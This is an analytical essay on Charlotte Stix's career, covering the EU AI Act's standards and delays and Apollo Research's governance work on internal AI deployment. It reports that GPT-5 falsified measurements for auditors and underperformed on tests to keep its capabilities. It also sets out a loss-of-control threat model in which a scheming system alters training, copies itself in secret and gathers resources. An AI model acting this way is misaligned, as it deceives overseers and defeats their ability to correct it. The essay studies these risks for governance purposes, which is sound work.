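Stix wrote in *Actionable Principles* that the Guidelines' seven requirements had formed the basis of the duties the Commission was planning for high-risk AI. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, largely supports this. Its preamble lists the seven as non-binding principles, and its main duties cover many of the same topics. Those duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or that serve as safety components in machinery.

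| Requirement in the Guidelines | What the AI Act does with it for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Binding. Overseers must be able to halt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding, with duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Binding rules on data quality; privacy mostly remains a matter for data protection law |
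| Transparency | Binding duties to keep logs and give users clear instructions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly binding: developers must check their data for bias and make systems accessible to disabled people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly left to voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Binding duties on conformity checks and the reporting of serious incidents |

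The requirements that engineers can test became binding most fully. Those that call for a judgement about society mostly stayed voluntary or were narrowed to something measurable. "Fairness", for example, became largely a duty to examine datasets.

The Act also revived some of what the AI HLEG had dropped. It bans two of the uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out: social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. AI systems that deal with people must generally make clear that they are AI. Military systems fall outside the Act. The bans complicate Stix's account of how principles influence law, because legislators took much of the Act's structure from the Guidelines but added prohibitions that the expert group had failed to agree on.

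### Late standards and a postponed law

The Act states its duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards written by European standards bodies. A company that follows these standards can presume its product complies with the law. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, questions whether bodies that exist partly to serve industry have the legitimacy to settle matters of citizens' rights. The EU seems to share some of this unease. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) found that the EU had intervened in the drafting to an exceptional degree, taking part in working groups, especially on fundamental rights.

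The work has also proved technically difficult. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), mature and shared methods for assessing AI are still emerging, and assessment is harder because AI is often one component of a larger system. Transparency, for example, was one of the seven requirements in 2019, but Söderlund (2025) argued in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* that it still needed translating into clearly defined measures.

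The Commission had expected the standards in 2025 and cited their delay as a reason to postpone the law. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement also reflected a wider turn towards deregulation in Brussels. Csernatoni (2025) had already described this turn in *The EU's AI Power Play* and warned that the EU could lose its credibility as a setter of norms because of it.

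Stix's description of EU policy as coherent is harder to defend now that the EU has postponed the central duties of its main AI law before they applied. Her argument about tools has held up better. The Guidelines had official backing, wide consultation and eventually a binding law behind them, but companies will not have to meet the high-risk duties until more than eight years after the Guidelines appeared, partly because nobody had finished the instructions for meeting them.

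## Apollo Research and the governance of AI used inside companies

Stix completed her thesis in April 2023. The next firmly dated document linking her to an employer is a report she wrote at Apollo Research in April 2025, but she had probably joined earlier. According to Apollo Research's *EU Policy Researcher*, a job advertisement from late 2024, the recruit would work under the Head of AI Governance, which was her title. Apollo Research (2024) mentions a small governance team in its May review of its first year but does not name its members. No reliable source gives the month she started or accounts for her time between Eindhoven and Apollo.

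### What Apollo does

Apollo opened in May 2023 and has its main office in London. Its chief concern is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming system would behave well whenever it thought people were checking, so it could pass an ordinary test. Apollo's researchers therefore build situations in which a model could reach its goal more easily by deceiving someone, and record what it does.

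For the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo Research showed a language model misleading its user under pressure. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier o3, but would still give auditors falsified measurements to avoid a regulatory violation and deliberately underperform in tests to avoid losing capabilities. The goals that the testers wrote into its instructions strongly affected its behavior. Such tests are good evidence that a model can deceive, but much weaker evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use.

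The governance team turns such findings into advice for governments. Besides Stix, Apollo Research lists three policy and governance researchers. The tasks in the 2024 advertisement included working on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and interpreting articles of the AI Act. Stix's EU experience was presumably useful for this work.

According to the same advertisement, most of the team's work up to that point was not public and went directly to decision-makers. The team also gives private demonstrations and briefings. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* lists meetings with the EU's AI Office, the British, Korean and French AI institutes, officers from several US intelligence agencies, congressional staff and members of the House of Lords. The team has access to many officials, but it is much harder to tell what they did with its advice. An earlier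 edition of the overview mentions input to the EU code and to "multiple U.S. bills", but does not identify the bills or any changes to them.

An older, undated Apollo Research staff list, *Our Team*, lists Stix as Head of AI Governance. By July 2026, the organisation's site listed her as Chief Governance Officer. Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in January 2026.

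### The case for watching internal use

Governments mostly concentrate on AI systems that reach the public, but a developer may use a system for months before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making an AI system available for use only inside the organisation that developed it. Stix is the first of the paper's nine authors. The paper covers only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, because a small specialised program is unlikely to do severe harm wherever a company runs it.

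They expect companies to keep their best systems in-house for two reasons. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a company that could expand from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more from using its system than from selling access to it. Second, if the first company to build a system that matches human abilities takes most of the market, it has little reason to let rivals use the tools that got it there, or even to tell them how much progress it has made.

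Their evidence that this had already begun was thin, as they acknowledge. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and a voice generator for more than a year. Meta had a system for writing software tests that it used only on its own platforms. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, planned to release nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. Apart from the start-up's plan, these cases mostly show delay, which can have other causes. The authors note that OpenAI used the voice generator's delay for safety research.

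Later events support the first reason better than the second. Companies are plainly handing research to AI. Apollo's chief executive notes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) that Anthropic's chief model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by late summer 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. But Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, which a company trying to hide its progress from competitors would be unlikely to do.

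Stix and colleagues then ask how an internal system might differ from a public one. It might have fewer safeguards, since researchers commonly experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. It might also have wider permissions, allowing it to read the company's code, write new code and run it without a person's approval. At the extreme, it could alter the training or monitoring of its own successor. Access might extend to the whole staff, one team or only the chief executive, and some of the users might be other AI systems. Much of this is conjecture. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence on what permissions companies give their internal systems, or on whether they check these systems less carefully.

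### Two threats

The first threat is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The argument begins with training, which may give a system goals its developers did not intend, either because they rewarded the wrong thing or because good behaviour in training did not carry over to real use. Whatever those goals are, computing power and avoiding shutdown would help the system achieve them, so it may come to pursue these as well. Hiding its goals would help too, since developers who noticed the problem would correct it. If a company then used this system for AI research, it would help to build a more capable successor, which would help to build the next, while people reviewed a shrinking share of the work. According to Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a summary of the longer report, a scheming system in this position could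 change how the company trains its models, make hidden copies of itself and gather resources until people could no longer realistically intervene.

The argument is weakest in moving from capable systems to hidden goals. In 2025 the evidence cited for this step was limited to "incompetent scheming" in controlled settings. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) still treats the matter as unresolved, listing among its central research questions whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against them will fail. The size of the risk depends heavily on the answers, but the argument for oversight does not require them to be yes, because a company that couldn't detect scheming would want to limit the damage either way.

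Others now take the risk very seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why he decided to join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He sees a meaningful risk that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities will lead to irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He also cites an OpenAI prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though his own estimate ranges from several months to several years.

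The second threat is that people could use AI to gain unchecked power. If a company's AI systems speed up the research that improves them, the company could come to rival a state in economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. It would have none of a state's democratic checks, and a small group, or one person, might use its systems to stage a coup. An AI that faithfully obeyed its owner would suit the plotters better than a misaligned one, so progress on alignment alone would not prevent this.

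### Existing law and other dangerous industries

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU to see whether any already covered internal use. In most cases the word "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included internal use. EU law distinguishes between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and the second can cover a developer's own use. Stix had recommended this kind of landscape assessment in *Actionable Principles*.

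The finding is useful to a regulator looking for powers it already has, but it is modest, because many of the texts were only proposals and a company's lawyers would argue for the narrower reading. Apollo later wrote a memorandum on the AI Act alone, arguing that the Act covers internal deployment and discussing exceptions and objections. An obvious difficulty is that the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and a company could describe automated AI research that way.

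The comparison with other industries is more persuasive. Rules for dangerous pathogens, toxins, new chemicals and pesticides apply while the substance is still in the laboratory, even if it is never sold. The authors found that these fields similarly require developers to assess the risks, share safety information with selected parties, and restrict who may handle the product. They also looked at nuclear reactors and experimental aircraft. Oversight before sale is therefore normal for hazardous products, and AI is the exception. The comparison is less useful for deciding what an inspector should look for. A toxicologist can measure how poisonous a pesticide is, but, as the authors point out, a test that finds no scheming does not establish that there is none.

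### Five recommendations, addressed to companies

The report recommends several layers of protection, so that one may catch what another misses:

1. Companies should extend their safety policies to internal use and test systems for scheming before staff start using them.
2. They should set rules on who may use an internal system and for what, with different levels of access.
3. A technical team should monitor internal use, and a separate board should oversee decisions about it.
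4. Companies should share information on capabilities, test results and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies.
5. They should prepare emergency plans with governments for cases where the other layers fail.

The report says it addresses companies because its scope is limited, and that it takes no position on where intervention would work best. It also suggests that governments offer energy and security in return for information.

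The proposals suit the first threat much better than the second. A company that fears its own AI system has good reason to monitor it. But if the danger is that the company's leaders will misuse the system, an internal board is a poor safeguard, since they may be able to appoint its members or ignore it. In that case the fourth recommendation matters most, and it works only if the information reaches an agency that the company does not control. Leaders who would misuse the system are also the least likely to follow a voluntary scheme.

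### What laws and companies cover now

Legislators have since filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. Under the EU's code of practice, companies are to describe how they use their models, including to develop and test other models. New York's RAISE Act also requires reports on frontier AI.

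Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026) that these rules leave the content of the reports largely open. Building on the Apollo report, they try to supply the missing detail. They want companies to disclose, for example, how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors.

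Charnock and colleagues accept the risks that Stix and colleagues describe but reject their definition of internal deployment because of the word "exclusively". It leaves out any model that a company also sells to the public, even if the same model is writing the company's training code with privileges that no customer has. Charnock and colleagues instead define internal deployment by the task, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. Their definition is better for a regulator, because under Apollo's a company could escape the rules by releasing the model. Others have nevertheless adopted Apollo's definition, including Kwon and Casper in another 2026 paper, which Charnock and colleagues cite.

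Companies may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, speed up the race with competitors, or help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would publish only general summaries and give regulators or trusted outsiders the details in confidence. They concede that this cannot remove the risk that a regulator will find a company's practices concerning. (A regulator might consider that the main benefit.)

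An incident at OpenAI bears out one of the Apollo report's more specific predictions, that companies would discover some dangers only by using their systems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited use. The case also counts somewhat against the picture of secret, unsupervised use, since OpenAI noticed the failures, suspended access and told the public.

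Some companies have also let outsiders examine their internal work. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In November 2026 Apollo announced a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators would spend four months looking at training, testing and internal deployment, and publish reports. The pilot goes well beyond testing a finished model shortly before release, and is probably the closest any company has come to what Stix and her co-authors asked for. But it is an arrangement between two organisations, and OpenAI could presumably decline to repeat it.

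### The loss of control playbook and later work

Apollo's next large governance report was *The Loss of Control Playbook*. According to the playbook, officials increasingly worry about loss of control but don't agree on what the term covers or how to measure it. The playbook distinguishes degrees of loss of control so that governments can match their response to its severity. It recommends measures they can take now, despite the scientific uncertainty, and analyses how society might drift into a "state of vulnerability", in which loss of control becomes much easier. In its overview, Apollo credits the playbook to its governance team and does not name the authors.

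The team has also written about a reporting system for AI incidents, modelled on those in nuclear power, aviation and biosafety, and about early warning signs of dangerous capabilities. Apollo published an article in *TIME* with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the need for transparency about AI used inside companies.

Apollo's more recent work on government purchasing is aimed at American defence and intelligence agencies, which already require AI to be reliable and governable. Apollo argues that a model capable of scheming may be neither, so the agencies should add tests for scheming to their existing procedures. An official can accept this without holding any view on whether AI might one day escape human control. Stix and Maas recommended this kind of agreement in 2021, when they urged people with different worries to support the same policy. The vocabulary has changed since Stix's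 years in Brussels, though, with national security largely replacing trustworthiness and fundamental rights.

Public statements from 2026 are hard to attribute to Stix with certainty. In June, Apollo published a map of how automated AI research could lead to loss of control, and in November it called for policymakers to be able to see how leading companies are handing work over to AI. Both publications continue the argument of her 2025 report, but Apollo's listings show no authors. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, made the organisation's most prominent appearance of the year, before a US Senate subcommittee in September.

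### Who pays Apollo

Apollo evaluates models for companies that pay it and advises governments on how to regulate those companies. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies Apollo works with. An evaluator that depends on a few large customers has a reason not to upset them.

Apollo replies in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive a fair market price for their work, as in established industries. Apollo refuses any contract in which payment depends on the result, and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its findings.

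These are sensible rules against bias in a single evaluation, and the GPT-5 results show that Apollo publishes unwelcome findings. The rules do less to counter an evaluator's wish to be hired again. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law requires many of them to be audited, and regulators supervise the auditors. An AI company is freer to choose another evaluator or, in many cases, to use none. Apollo's relationship with OpenAI is also visibly warm, and its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, carries praise from an OpenAI co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist.

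The conversion to a public benefit corporation added a second conflict, which concerns Stix's team more directly. Apollo Research (2026) gave growing demand as a reason for the change and wrote that it intended to "build out and shape" a large market for AI safety. It raised money from investors, set up a product team and now sells Watcher, which monitors AI agents as they write code. The 2025 report had recommended tests for scheming and technical monitoring of internal use, so governments that followed it would create customers for Apollo. The report appeared nine months before the conversion, and its advice may well be right. But the published conflict-of-interest rules cover evaluations, not policy advice that would increase demand for Apollo's own products.

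As precautions, Apollo still funds part of its governance work with philanthropic money and reserves certain board seats for independent directors, who are allowed to put its mission ahead of other considerations. The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee. When Apollo announced the arrangement, he held one of the board's three seats, so the other two directors could outvote him.
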